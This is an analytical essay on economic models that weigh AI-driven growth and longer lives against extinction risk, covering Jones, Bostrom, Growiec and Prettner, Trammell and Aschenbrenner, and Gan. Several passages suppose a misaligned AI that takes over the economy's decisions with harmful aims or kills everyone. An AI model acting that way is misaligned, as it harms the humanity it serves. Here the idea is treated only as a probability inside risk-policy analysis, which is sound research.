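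In the slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones sums up this result by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. The slides put the cutoff at "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, but that holds only for γ = 3. At γ = 2, 10 per cent growth provides two-thirds of the gain from infinite consumption, and near γ = 1 far less, although Jones remarks in the SIEPR article that the two would be equally good.

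When γ is 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones calls this unappealing and takes it as support for the usual assumption that γ is above 1.

But new goods may raise the ceiling on utility. In Trammell's model, doubling the range of goods tripled the gain from unlimited consumption at γ = 2. If AI had the same effect here and ordinary growth brought no new goods, utility could rise from 6 to 9 instead of 7, and the cutoff would rise from 7.1 to 28 per cent. Halving death rates would raise the cutoff by a similar amount, as Jones also finds.

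### Growth that continues without AI

The simpler model assumes that consumption never grows again once people switch the AI off, which makes running the AI look better than it should.

Suppose instead that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year whenever the AI is off, and that growth and risk unfold over time. A year of AI then raises consumption at every later date by about 8 per cent, but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole future. The table shows the values of the gain and the risk at the start, using the same 2 per cent discount rate.

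| γ | Gain from a year of AI, in years of present consumption | Expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

Only the person whose γ is 1 should switch the AI on. Their gain from each further year stays at 4, while the expected loss rises as they get richer and reaches 4 when consumption is 2.7 times its present level. That takes 10 years rather than 40, and the total risk is just under 10 per cent instead of 33. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, anyone whose γ is above about 1.17 should not switch the AI on.

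The discount rate now also matters. If each year counted for only 1 per cent less than the year before, the person with γ at 1 would gain nothing by starting, because the future without AI would be worth too much to put at risk. Jones's result of a one-in-three gamble therefore depends on logarithmic utility, a low yearly risk and an economy that cannot grow without AI.

### Whether the curves fit what people pay for safety

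By fixing v at 6 for every γ, Jones matches what Americans pay for safety now, but not how this changes with income. The money value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by one per cent, u(c) rises by 1/v per cent and u′(c) falls by γ per cent, so the money value should rise by

γ + 1/v per cent.

With v at 6 and γ at 2, that is 2.2 per cent. Someone whose income doubled would pay over four times as much for the same small reduction in risk.

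Studies find a much weaker response. *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* (Kaplow, 2005) reports estimates of 0.5 to 0.6 per cent from labour and product markets, and Kaplow argues that they are hard to square with the high risk aversion that financial economists find. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York applies the point to Jones's model, taking a range of 0.5 to 1 per cent and inferring a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8.

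Values of γ that low imply taking reckless risks. At γ = 0.5, v falls from 6 towards 2 as people get richer, so it never reaches 10, the level at which they should stop running the AI. They would run it for ever at a 1 per cent yearly risk, which makes eventual extinction certain. Few people would accept that advice, so the studies of safety spending, which mostly compare people on ordinary incomes who face small risks, do not show that γ is 0.5. The studies do show that no CRRA curve with a fixed constant fits everything known about money and life, and they are evidence against treating a γ of 2 or 3 as the safe default.

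The figure of 6 is uncertain. In the 2025 slides, Jones allows the value of a life to range from $5 million to $15 million, which puts v between roughly 3 and 9. In the simpler model with a 1 per cent yearly risk, someone with γ = 1 and v = 9 would run the AI for 10 years, at a total risk of about 10 per cent, and so would someone with γ = 2 and v = 3. Uncertainty about the value of life can therefore matter as much as the choice between logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and a γ of 2.

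### What counts as a catastrophe

The cutoffs depend on the assumption that a catastrophe leaves everyone with the same utility as death, which is set at zero only as a choice of scale. Lashkari asks about catastrophes without deaths, such as mass unemployment or power concentrated in a few hands. If the catastrophe left people with half the wellbeing they would have had without AI, the cutoff for 10 per cent growth at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 9.3 per cent. If it left them as far below zero as life without AI is above it, the cutoff would fall to 2.5 per cent.

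Ruan calls models of this kind indispensable, but objects that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. A future in which people are rich and alive but have lost control of their affairs would count as a success in Jones's model.

Jones also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. The certain death of 10 per cent of the population is exactly as bad as a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies, because each person faces the same chance of death either way. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also ends everything humanity might have gone on to do, and Jones acknowledges that their view would lower the cutoffs. Someone who counted extinction as twice as bad as the deaths alone would halve every cutoff in the single gamble. In the simpler model they would not run the AI at all, even with γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, because twice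 6 is more than 10.

Faster population growth can also raise the cutoff. The online essay *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* starts from a version of the model in which AI lengthens lives and the cutoff is 30 per cent. If AI also raised population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the cutoff would be 52 per cent, provided each additional person counts equally. If additional people count for less as the population grows, the cutoff is 36 per cent with a logarithmic curve and 8 per cent with a steeper one. These differences depend on how one values creating people, which evidence about γ cannot settle.

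According to the essay, a rule for one gamble can also lead to ruin when people apply it repeatedly. Ten separate gambles, each with a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction, carry a combined risk of 39 per cent. One reader of the essay doubts that growth could be infinite and expects a burst followed by successive slowdowns. With γ at 2, this makes little difference because most of the gain comes early, at modest levels of wealth.

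*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with ours, would harm people. The model can include this doubt in δ. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI is misaligned and a one-in-ten chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, δ is 2 per cent.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and the cutoffs are no better than the numbers behind them. Jones does not claim to predict or prescribe. But the calculation establishes some things that words alone would not, such as how little is left to gain beyond 10 per cent growth when γ is 2, and how much the answer changes when the yearly risk rises from 1 to 2 per cent. It therefore answers the complaint that the equations only restate the point that people who care little about enormous wealth should not risk their lives for it. Lashkari suggests that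 one way to act on such uncertainty is to plan for the worst probability one finds credible. A planner who thought the yearly risk lay anywhere between 1 and 2 per cent would then leave the AI off at every γ in Jones's table.

The model also gives everyone an equal share in the growth, and people who expected less than that should accept less risk.

### Using AI later instead of never

Neither model includes the option of waiting. In the simpler one, T is the amount of AI people use, and when they start makes no difference. In the single gamble, people adopt AI today or never, so the cutoffs are the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is never getting faster growth. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk, and to apply the cutoffs only when waiting would no longer reduce it.

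By the same equations, with γ at 2, giving up 10 per cent growth for good loses 16.7 years of present consumption, but getting it a year late loses only 0.65. The future with AI is worth 342 years, so these losses are 4.9 per cent and 0.19 per cent of its value. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.2 percentage points. At γ = 1, the delay loses 4 years of consumption and the future is worth 550, so the reduction has to be about 0.7 points.

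A risk below the cutoff therefore does not by itself justify launching at once. Suppose γ is 2, and the risk is 4 per cent now but would be 3 per cent after a year of safety work. Launching now has an expected value of 328 years of present consumption, compared with 325 for never launching and 331 for launching after the year of safety work.

Delay also gives people a safe year before the launch, even if the launch then kills them. When the risk is 4 per cent, counting that year lowers the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay from 0.19 percentage points to about 0.12. The model can't be used to judge whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by even that much, because it leaves out safety research, rival developers and any way for people to learn how dangerous the AI is.

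## Adding longer lives, which diminishing returns to consumption do not shrink

People die during a delay, and a high γ does little to reduce the loss from deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. With γ at 2, a year of an average American's life has a utility of 6, and unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7. An extra year of life at average consumption therefore adds as much utility as raising consumption from average to unlimited for six years.

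### Why richer people spend more on staying alive

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones use this contrast to explain why societies spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer. As Bostrom summarises the argument, the marginal utility of consumption falls quickly while extra years of life keep their value. People who already live comfortably get little from a better car, but an extra year gives them more time to enjoy everything they own. A γ of 2 probably exaggerates the effect, though, because what people pay for safety rises much less with income than that value implies.

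### Halving the death rate

Jones extends the single gamble on adopting AI by assuming that AI also halves the yearly chance of dying from other causes, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable risk. The column for a lower death rate without faster growth follows from the same equations.

| γ | 10% growth only | Half the death rate only | Both |
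|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

As γ rises, the acceptable risk falls steeply for faster growth but hardly changes for longer lives. At γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of present consumption. Faster growth raises its value to 342 years, and halving the death rate as well raises it to 458. With both, the acceptable risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29 per cent.

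Jones explains the difference by saying that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". A person loses the same thing by dying of heart disease as by dying in an AI catastrophe, so a lower chance of one can directly offset a higher chance of the other. Extra consumption, by contrast, adds less utility the more a person already consumes.

The result depends on a very large medical advance. If AI reduced the death rate by only a tenth, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would be 9.7 per cent.

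Longer lives also raise the loss from a delay. In the same model at γ = 2, waiting a year for 10 per cent growth and a halved death rate loses 2.95 years of present consumption, compared with 0.65 for the growth alone. The delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the growth alone.

### Lower discounting and population growth

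Jones finds that people who care more about the future accept less risk of extinction only if AI leaves death rates unchanged.

The discount rate in this model is pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate, because total welfare includes everyone who will ever live. Jones lowers pure time preference minus the birth rate from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent and supposes that AI makes consumption infinite. At γ = 2, this change lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if the death rate stays the same, since people would be risking a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, and the acceptable risk also reaches 91 per cent at γ = 3.

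With these numbers, the effective discount rate is 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it. All future years together are therefore worth 182 present years without AI and 2,000 with it. Since the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much, a one-in-eleven chance of it is roughly as good as the certainty of a future without AI.

Much of this comes from additional people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. Jones also gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, so the population doubles once, and the acceptable risk is 50 per cent. Counting only people alive today, with no time preference, gives a similar 52 per cent at γ = 2.

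If people had fewer children as lives lengthened, so that the population followed the same path as before, longer lives would add nothing to Jones's total, and the acceptable risk would drop back to 3.1 per cent. The figure above 90 per cent therefore depends on the moral view that creating more people is a benefit, and on births not falling.

### Bostrom's 97 per cent

Bostrom avoids the question of future people by counting only those alive today. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. He supposes superintelligence could keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years.

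If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure comes from the simplest model and is not a recommendation, because that model leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom's next model includes that option, and in it someone who faces a 95 per cent risk should usually wait. Bostrom also says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

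### When to launch

In the timing model, safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a constant percentage each year. Let p be the risk from launching now and λ the rate at which the risk falls. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly chance of death before a launch, and m₁ = 1/1,400 the yearly chance after a successful one.

Waiting lowers the risk at a rate of λp. It also exposes people to a chance m₀ of dying first, which costs them a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is m₀(1 − p). The time spent waiting is life too, worth m₁ as a share of a 1,400-year life. People should launch when the gain from waiting no longer exceeds the loss:

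λp = m₀(1 − p) − m₁,

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, λ is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, that takes 9.4 years.

Discounting reduces the value of distant centuries most, so a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97 to 44 per cent. In the timing model, the same rate adds 0.03 to the denominator, so people wait until the risk falls to 15.1 per cent.

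The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. The last two columns use the 3 per cent discount rate and assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good as it is now.

| Risk if launched now | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good | Life twice as good, with diminishing value of life years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
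| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

The pace of safety work matters as much as the starting risk. If safety work removes half the risk each year, people who face a 50 per cent risk and do not discount the future should wait 3.9 years. If it removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, they should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. At that slower pace, they should wait 29 years if they discount the future at 3 per cent a year.

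These waits are probably too short for another reason. Bostrom models a remaining life of 40 years as a constant 2.5 per cent yearly chance of death, but only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, since most people alive today are far from old age. At a death rate of 1 per cent, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk has fallen to 8 per cent. Starting from a 20 per cent risk without discounting, the wait would be almost nine years instead of eight months.

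### Pausing once the system exists

Safety work may also speed up when researchers can study the actual system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready now, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent.

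If the system is still years away, the same model often favours reaching it sooner and then pausing, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That advice depends on assumed rates of safety progress and on people being willing to pause when competition is likely to be fiercest.

Bostrom also models safety tests that can pass or fail. People then do better by choosing when to launch with a rule based on the results than by fixing a launch date in advance. In the scenario above, if people start out unsure how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent.

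### Diminishing value of life years

Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. To allow for this, Bostrom applies a CRRA curve with γ at 0.26 to a person's total quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health. A person would then accept the toss only if heads gave them at least 2.6 times their remaining lifespan. A life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, although it is 35 times as long.

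As the last two columns of the table show, this curve lengthens the best wait by a year or two in most cases where waiting makes sense. With γ at 0.35, the top of Bostrom's range, the best wait at a 50 per cent risk rises to 9 years.

This γ is not interchangeable with the one for consumption, because a γ of 1 or more in the formula for life years would make immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk would be acceptable.

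Diminishing returns to consumption enter Bostrom's model through the quality of life. The model can assume that life becomes twice as good, but at γ = 2 even unlimited consumption would make it only a sixth better. Better health or new kinds of goods would have to supply the rest of the gain. At γ = 1, consumption would have to rise 400-fold to double the quality of life.

### Deaths and lost consumption in a year's delay

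Suppose that 1 per cent of people die each year, that γ is 2, and that AI would raise consumption a hundredfold. A year's delay costs 0.99 years of present consumption per head in lost consumption. To add the deaths, multiply the death rate by the share of deaths AI would have prevented, the years each person saved would have gained, and the value of a year of life. After the leap that value is about 7 years of present consumption. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths and given each person saved another 40 years, the loss is

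0.01 × 0.5 × 40 × 7 = 1.4 years of consumption per head.

The table gives the loss from deaths for other assumptions, without discounting.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 10 years gained per person saved | 40 years gained | 200 years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 2.5 | 13 |

The loss from deaths equals the loss of consumption when the share of deaths prevented, multiplied by the years gained, comes to 14 years. A cure for one disease might give an older patient ten more years before something else killed them, so the loss from deaths is smaller in that case even if AI could cure nearly everything. If AI could slow or reverse ageing, the loss from deaths is usually larger. With Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years, it would be about 91 years of consumption.

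Time preference matters much more here than in the loss of consumption, because most of the years gained are far in the future. In Jones's case, where half the deaths are prevented and 200 years are gained, the loss is 7 years without time preference, 2.3 years at a rate of 1 per cent and 1 year at 3 per cent.

At γ = 1, the lost consumption is worth 4.6 years, and each year of life after the leap is worth 10.6. The loss from deaths is therefore larger than the loss of consumption only if the share of deaths prevented, multiplied by the years gained, exceeds about 43 years. So counting longer lives changes the estimate most for people who thought a high γ meant that delay would cause little loss of welfare.

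### Medicine without the riskiest systems

The lives lost to a delay are those that only the postponed system would have saved. Ordinary research continues during a pause, and medical work can continue with existing AI or less dangerous specialised systems. If these would prevent half of the same deaths just as soon, the figures in the table fall by half.

Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify a longer wait. If the system is ready now and the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years when death rates have already fallen to the level superintelligence would achieve. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3, it rises to 14.9 years. A foreseeable medical breakthrough has a similar effect, because people can already expect to survive a longer wait.

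But Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. The same must be true of treatments that superintelligence discovers, yet in the timing model, death rates fall on the day of launch.

Correcting this changes the advice only modestly, because a year's delay in launching would still postpone the treatments by a year. With a ten-year lag between launch and treatment, about a fifth of the people alive at the launch would die before they could benefit, at Bostrom's death rate. But for a 20 per cent risk and no discounting, the lag lengthens the best wait only from eight months to nine. In the example with a 1 per cent death rate, the same lag reduces the loss from deaths by about a tenth, or by a third with a 3 per cent time preference.

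A lag matters more if the delay does not lengthen it. If hospitals and regulators can run only a limited number of trials, and existing tools suggest more drugs than those trials can test, more advanced AI would save few extra lives until trial capacity grew. A pause would cause even fewer deaths if governments used it to expand that capacity.

### Whether a very long life is worth so much

On the "full cup" view, years of life beyond about seventy add little value, so much of the gain in these models disappears. The view also makes an early launch worse for the young, because they could lose years that count fully, while the old have already had most of theirs. Bostrom concludes that this view would make the optimal delay significantly longer.

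Bostrom rejects the view because good health and the company of friends who also expected to live long could make later years as good as earlier ones. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and those still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

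The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, even in poor health. It provides little evidence about the value of a ninth century of life, which nobody has experienced. An analyst can avoid having to estimate that value by capping the years gained at a few decades, as in the first two columns of the table of losses from deaths.

### What else people care about

Old people may favour a delay for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents and might want an earlier launch for their sake, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. This reply applies only to relatives who are already alive.

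In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He calls Bostrom's approach a motte-and-bailey, meaning that readers will take away a bold case for speed, while Bostrom can retreat to the modest claim that the paper only works out what one moral view implies. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered, but it might be part of a more plausible one.

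Even a modest concern for future generations can roughly double the wait before launch in Bostrom's timing model. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, with no discounting, people who care only about their own lifespans launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 18.6 per cent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent.

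Haggstrom also objects that the paper measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently after thinking about their own deaths. But if he is right, a calculation that implies they should accept a 20 per cent chance leaves out something they value.

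Haggstrom would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom, answering a similar complaint online, compared his paper to an analysis that helps a patient decide about surgery but leaves the decision to the patient. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can refuse surgery, whereas people who reject an early launch would face the same risk as those who wanted it.

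## Models that choose how fast to go and how much to spend on safety

In Jones's models of growth and extinction, the risk from AI is fixed, and people can only accept or refuse it. Governments can also slow AI down or pay for research that makes it safer. Several other models therefore let a planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises everyone's welfare, choose how fast to develop AI or how much to spend on safety. A higher γ usually makes the planner more cautious, but how much more varies widely between models.

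### How much risk to accept for explosive growth

Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who can let AI take over the economy's main decisions. They assume that growth stays at 1.75 per cent a year if humans keep making those decisions, and could reach 30 per cent if AI makes them. Disaster can then come in two ways. The AI may have harmful aims from the start, or it may begin with good aims that later go wrong and be unable to correct them. Suppose that the arrival of such AI, a takeover, harmful aims and a failure to correct good ones each have a probability of one half at the point where they matter. The chance of disaster is then

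½ × ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 19 per cent.

The planner maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) × M(t) × u(C(t)) dt,

where M(t) is the chance that humanity is still alive at date t. Utility is CRRA, shifted so that living at bare subsistence has a utility of zero, the same as death. With ρ at 3 per cent and growth of 30 per cent, the planner accepts a 45 per cent risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1, but only 0.28 per cent if γ is 1.5. (One sentence in the paper gives the second figure as 0.0028 per cent, but its table and summary have 0.28.) At γ = 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

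Acceptable risk falls far more steeply here than in Jones's models, and diminishing returns to consumption are only part of the reason. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. That would be about right if the model measured consumption in dollars and a person could survive on one dollar a year. Because subsistence is set so low, raising γ gives life today an extremely high value. The table compares the published results with the same calculation under Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

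| γ | Acceptable risk in the paper | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if that value is 6 | Fall in risk that would justify a year's delay, if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% | 1.7 points |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% | 0.6 points |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% | 0.4 points |

At γ = 2, the published model implies that a year of an average American's life is worth almost $2 billion. With a more realistic value, the planner is still cautious at a high γ but accepts a risk thousands of times larger. The last column applies when the planner can wait a year instead of choosing between now and never, and it assumes the initial risk is small.

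Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that brings rapid growth but is certain to destroy humanity at a known date. If γ is 1.5, the planner accepts this as long as extinction is at least 196 years away. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, 63 years is enough. Few people would agree to that, but the planner does because, at a 3 per cent discount rate, everything after the first 63 years has only 15 per cent of the total weight. Lowering ρ to 0.2 per cent raises the published figure from 196 years to more than 3,500.

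For an immediate risk, the effect of patience depends on γ, which measures how quickly marginal utility diminishes. At γ = 1, lowering the discount rate ρ from 5 to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable risk from 34 to 88 per cent, because the benefits of growth keep accumulating for centuries. At γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent, because most of the benefit comes early and patience mainly increases the value placed on the future that could be lost.

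The paper also estimates what share of consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger, but only for γ = 1. To remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption in every year. With logarithmic utility, giving up a share s for ever costs −ln(1−s)/ρ. Setting this equal to a tenth of the value of the future gives

−ln(1−s) = 0.1 × (10.8 + 10) = 2.08.

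The 10.8 is the value of a year of life today, and the 10 comes from future growth. If a year of life today were valued at 6 instead of 10.8, the share would be 80 per cent.

Such shares look less extreme later on, because income is growing by 30 per cent a year. Someone who gives up 87.5 per cent of it is about seven years behind where they would otherwise be. In the first year, though, they would have to live on an eighth of their present income.

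### From the value of a life to a safety budget

People should spend no more on reducing a risk than they would pay to remove it. The right amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger could come at any time in the next two decades, people could spread the payment over those years, at about 5 per cent of output a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

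The value of γ hardly affects this figure, because the $10 million already reflects how people trade money against risk at their present incomes, and a payment of 5 per cent barely changes marginal utility. Allowing for that change lowers the payment to 4.9 per cent if γ is 1 and 4.8 per cent if γ is 2. The value of γ would matter if people had to pay everything in one year. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, $100,000 is 2.5 years of consumption, and they would give up 92 per cent of that year's consumption if γ is 1 and 71 per cent if γ is 2.

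How much to spend on safety depends on how much risk the spending removes. If removing the whole risk is worth 5 per cent of output a year, and each 1 per cent of output spent halves the remaining risk, spending should stop at about 1.8 per cent of output, where the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. If each 1 per cent removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth. In most of the cases Jones tries, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year, or roughly $300 billion in the United States, is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

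A delay is another way of paying for safety, and its price does depend on γ. If putting off 10 per cent growth by a year removed a 1 per cent risk of death, worth 2.5 years of consumption, it would be a bargain at γ = 2, where the delay loses 0.65 years, and too expensive at γ = 1, where it loses 4. (Counting the greater value of life in a richer future would make it worthwhile at γ = 1 as well.)

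### Why a richer society may buy more safety

These calculations assume that waiting is safe, but nuclear weapons and engineered diseases will remain dangerous whatever happens to AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use "state risk" to mean the yearly danger from existing technology. If the world spends ten years at a level of technology with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 1 per cent. Spending only five years there would halve the total risk, while staying there forever would make a catastrophe certain eventually.

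Their model also lets a planner buy safety. Technology makes a consumption of A possible, and the planner allows people a share x of it, giving up the rest by banning risky methods or paying for protection. The yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant, β is greater than both α and 1, and α is above zero. Better technology is therefore more dangerous unless people hold back. The planner lowers x until the next sacrifice of consumption would cost as much as the safety it buys is worth:

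A × (Ax)^(−γ) = V × k × β × A^α × x^(β−1),

where V is the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. The left side is the marginal cost of holding back, which shrinks as people get richer if γ is above 1. V also levels off in that case, and solving the equation shows that the yearly risk is proportional to

A^(−(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)).

The exponent is negative, so risk falls as technology advances. Suppose that α is 1, β is 2 and technology makes a hundred times as much consumption possible. At γ = 2, people consume 4.6 times as much as before and the yearly risk falls by 78 per cent. At γ = 3, they consume only 3.2 times as much as before and the risk falls by 90 per cent. In both cases they give up over 95 per cent of possible consumption because they value the added safety more.

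At γ = 1, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls only because the future keeps getting more valuable. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/time, so the yearly risks add up without limit and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot and the planner buys little or no safety, so risk rises with technology at first and falls later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for income inequality. The argument requires a catastrophe that ends everything. If the catastrophe only cut everyone's consumption by a given percentage, as in much of Martin and Pindyck's work, richer and poorer people would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid it.

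On this view, slowing all technology delays the time when people are rich enough to be careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that total risk is usually lowest at a positive rate of technological growth, which may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

Some risk comes from taking a step forward, such as running a dangerous experiment for the first time. If each step is equally dangerous at any speed, going slower doesn't help, although stopping would. If hurried steps are more dangerous, one speed is safest. Suppose that at speed v each step adds a state risk of 1/v and a risk from haste of 4v, in some small unit. The total is 5 at normal speed (v = 1), falls to its minimum of 4 at half speed, and rises to 10.4 at a tenth of normal speed.

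The model provides only a weak objection to delaying AI, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up every technology together. They accept that holding back dangerous technologies while advancing protective ones may well be safer. A pause on the most powerful AI systems that let safety research and medicine continue would be one such policy, though it would still postpone any wealth and protection AI would have brought.

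According to the online essay *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised an early version of the model for making consumption the source of danger. He thinks the worst risks are more likely to come from new technology, in which case cutting consumption may not make a society safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 version answers this criticism because risk now depends directly on technology. But their planner can still always reduce risk by giving up consumption. Rival AI developers may not be able to do the same, since each can fear that the others will keep going. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can be more dangerous when policy fails badly enough.

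### Where the computing power for safety comes from

AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, build stronger systems and study safety. Gan examines whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay of no more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. To meet the cap, safety research must reduce the danger from the final system by a factor of about 57, which means halving it almost six times. Even if all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months. The work would therefore need at least 17 of the 30 months available, counting the 12-month delay. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

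Gan proposes a policy of doing safety research first and then following the normal path of development a year late. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the later development needs a smaller share of it. The chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent at the lowest productivity for which this version of the policy meets the cap.

None of this depends on γ, which affects only the estimate of what customers lose. The loss of 13 per cent over five years, mentioned at the start, assumes a γ of 0.5. If value were proportional to quantity, the loss would be only about 3 per cent, because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario and the services at the end of the five years would far exceed those customers missed at the start. With γ at 1 or more, the loss would be infinite, because customers get nothing for 30 months. A regulator who believed γ was that high would have to keep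 some services running.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies where a regulator should find more computing power for safety. The regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe, subject to a limit on the services that customers lose. Taking computing power from customers does not delay AI, but taking it from the research that makes systems more capable does.

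With γ at 0 or 0.25, all the extra computing power should come from services to customers in both of Gan's main cases. With γ at 0.5, the answer depends on what customers would gain when development ends. If they could then use most of the computing power freed from development, they would lose a lot by waiting, so the extra power should still come from their services. If they could not, some of it should come from capability research. With γ at 0.75, some should come from capability research in either case, because each further cut in services hurts customers more than the last.

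Gan describes the central value of γ, 0.5, as a choice rather than an estimate. Evidence on prices suggests a higher value. If customers pay what the last unit of service is worth to them, a one per cent rise in price reduces demand by 1/γ per cent. Short-run estimates of that reduction are just above one per cent, which implies a γ just below 1 and strengthens the case for slowing capability research. But customers may respond more in the long run, which would imply a lower γ, and the γ for AI services may differ from the γ for everything a person consumes.

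In this scenario, a small sacrifice by customers can make catastrophe much less likely. If they give up the equivalent of about two months of services, mostly near the start, the chance falls from 75 to 51 per cent with almost no delay.

### Speed limits when nobody knows the danger

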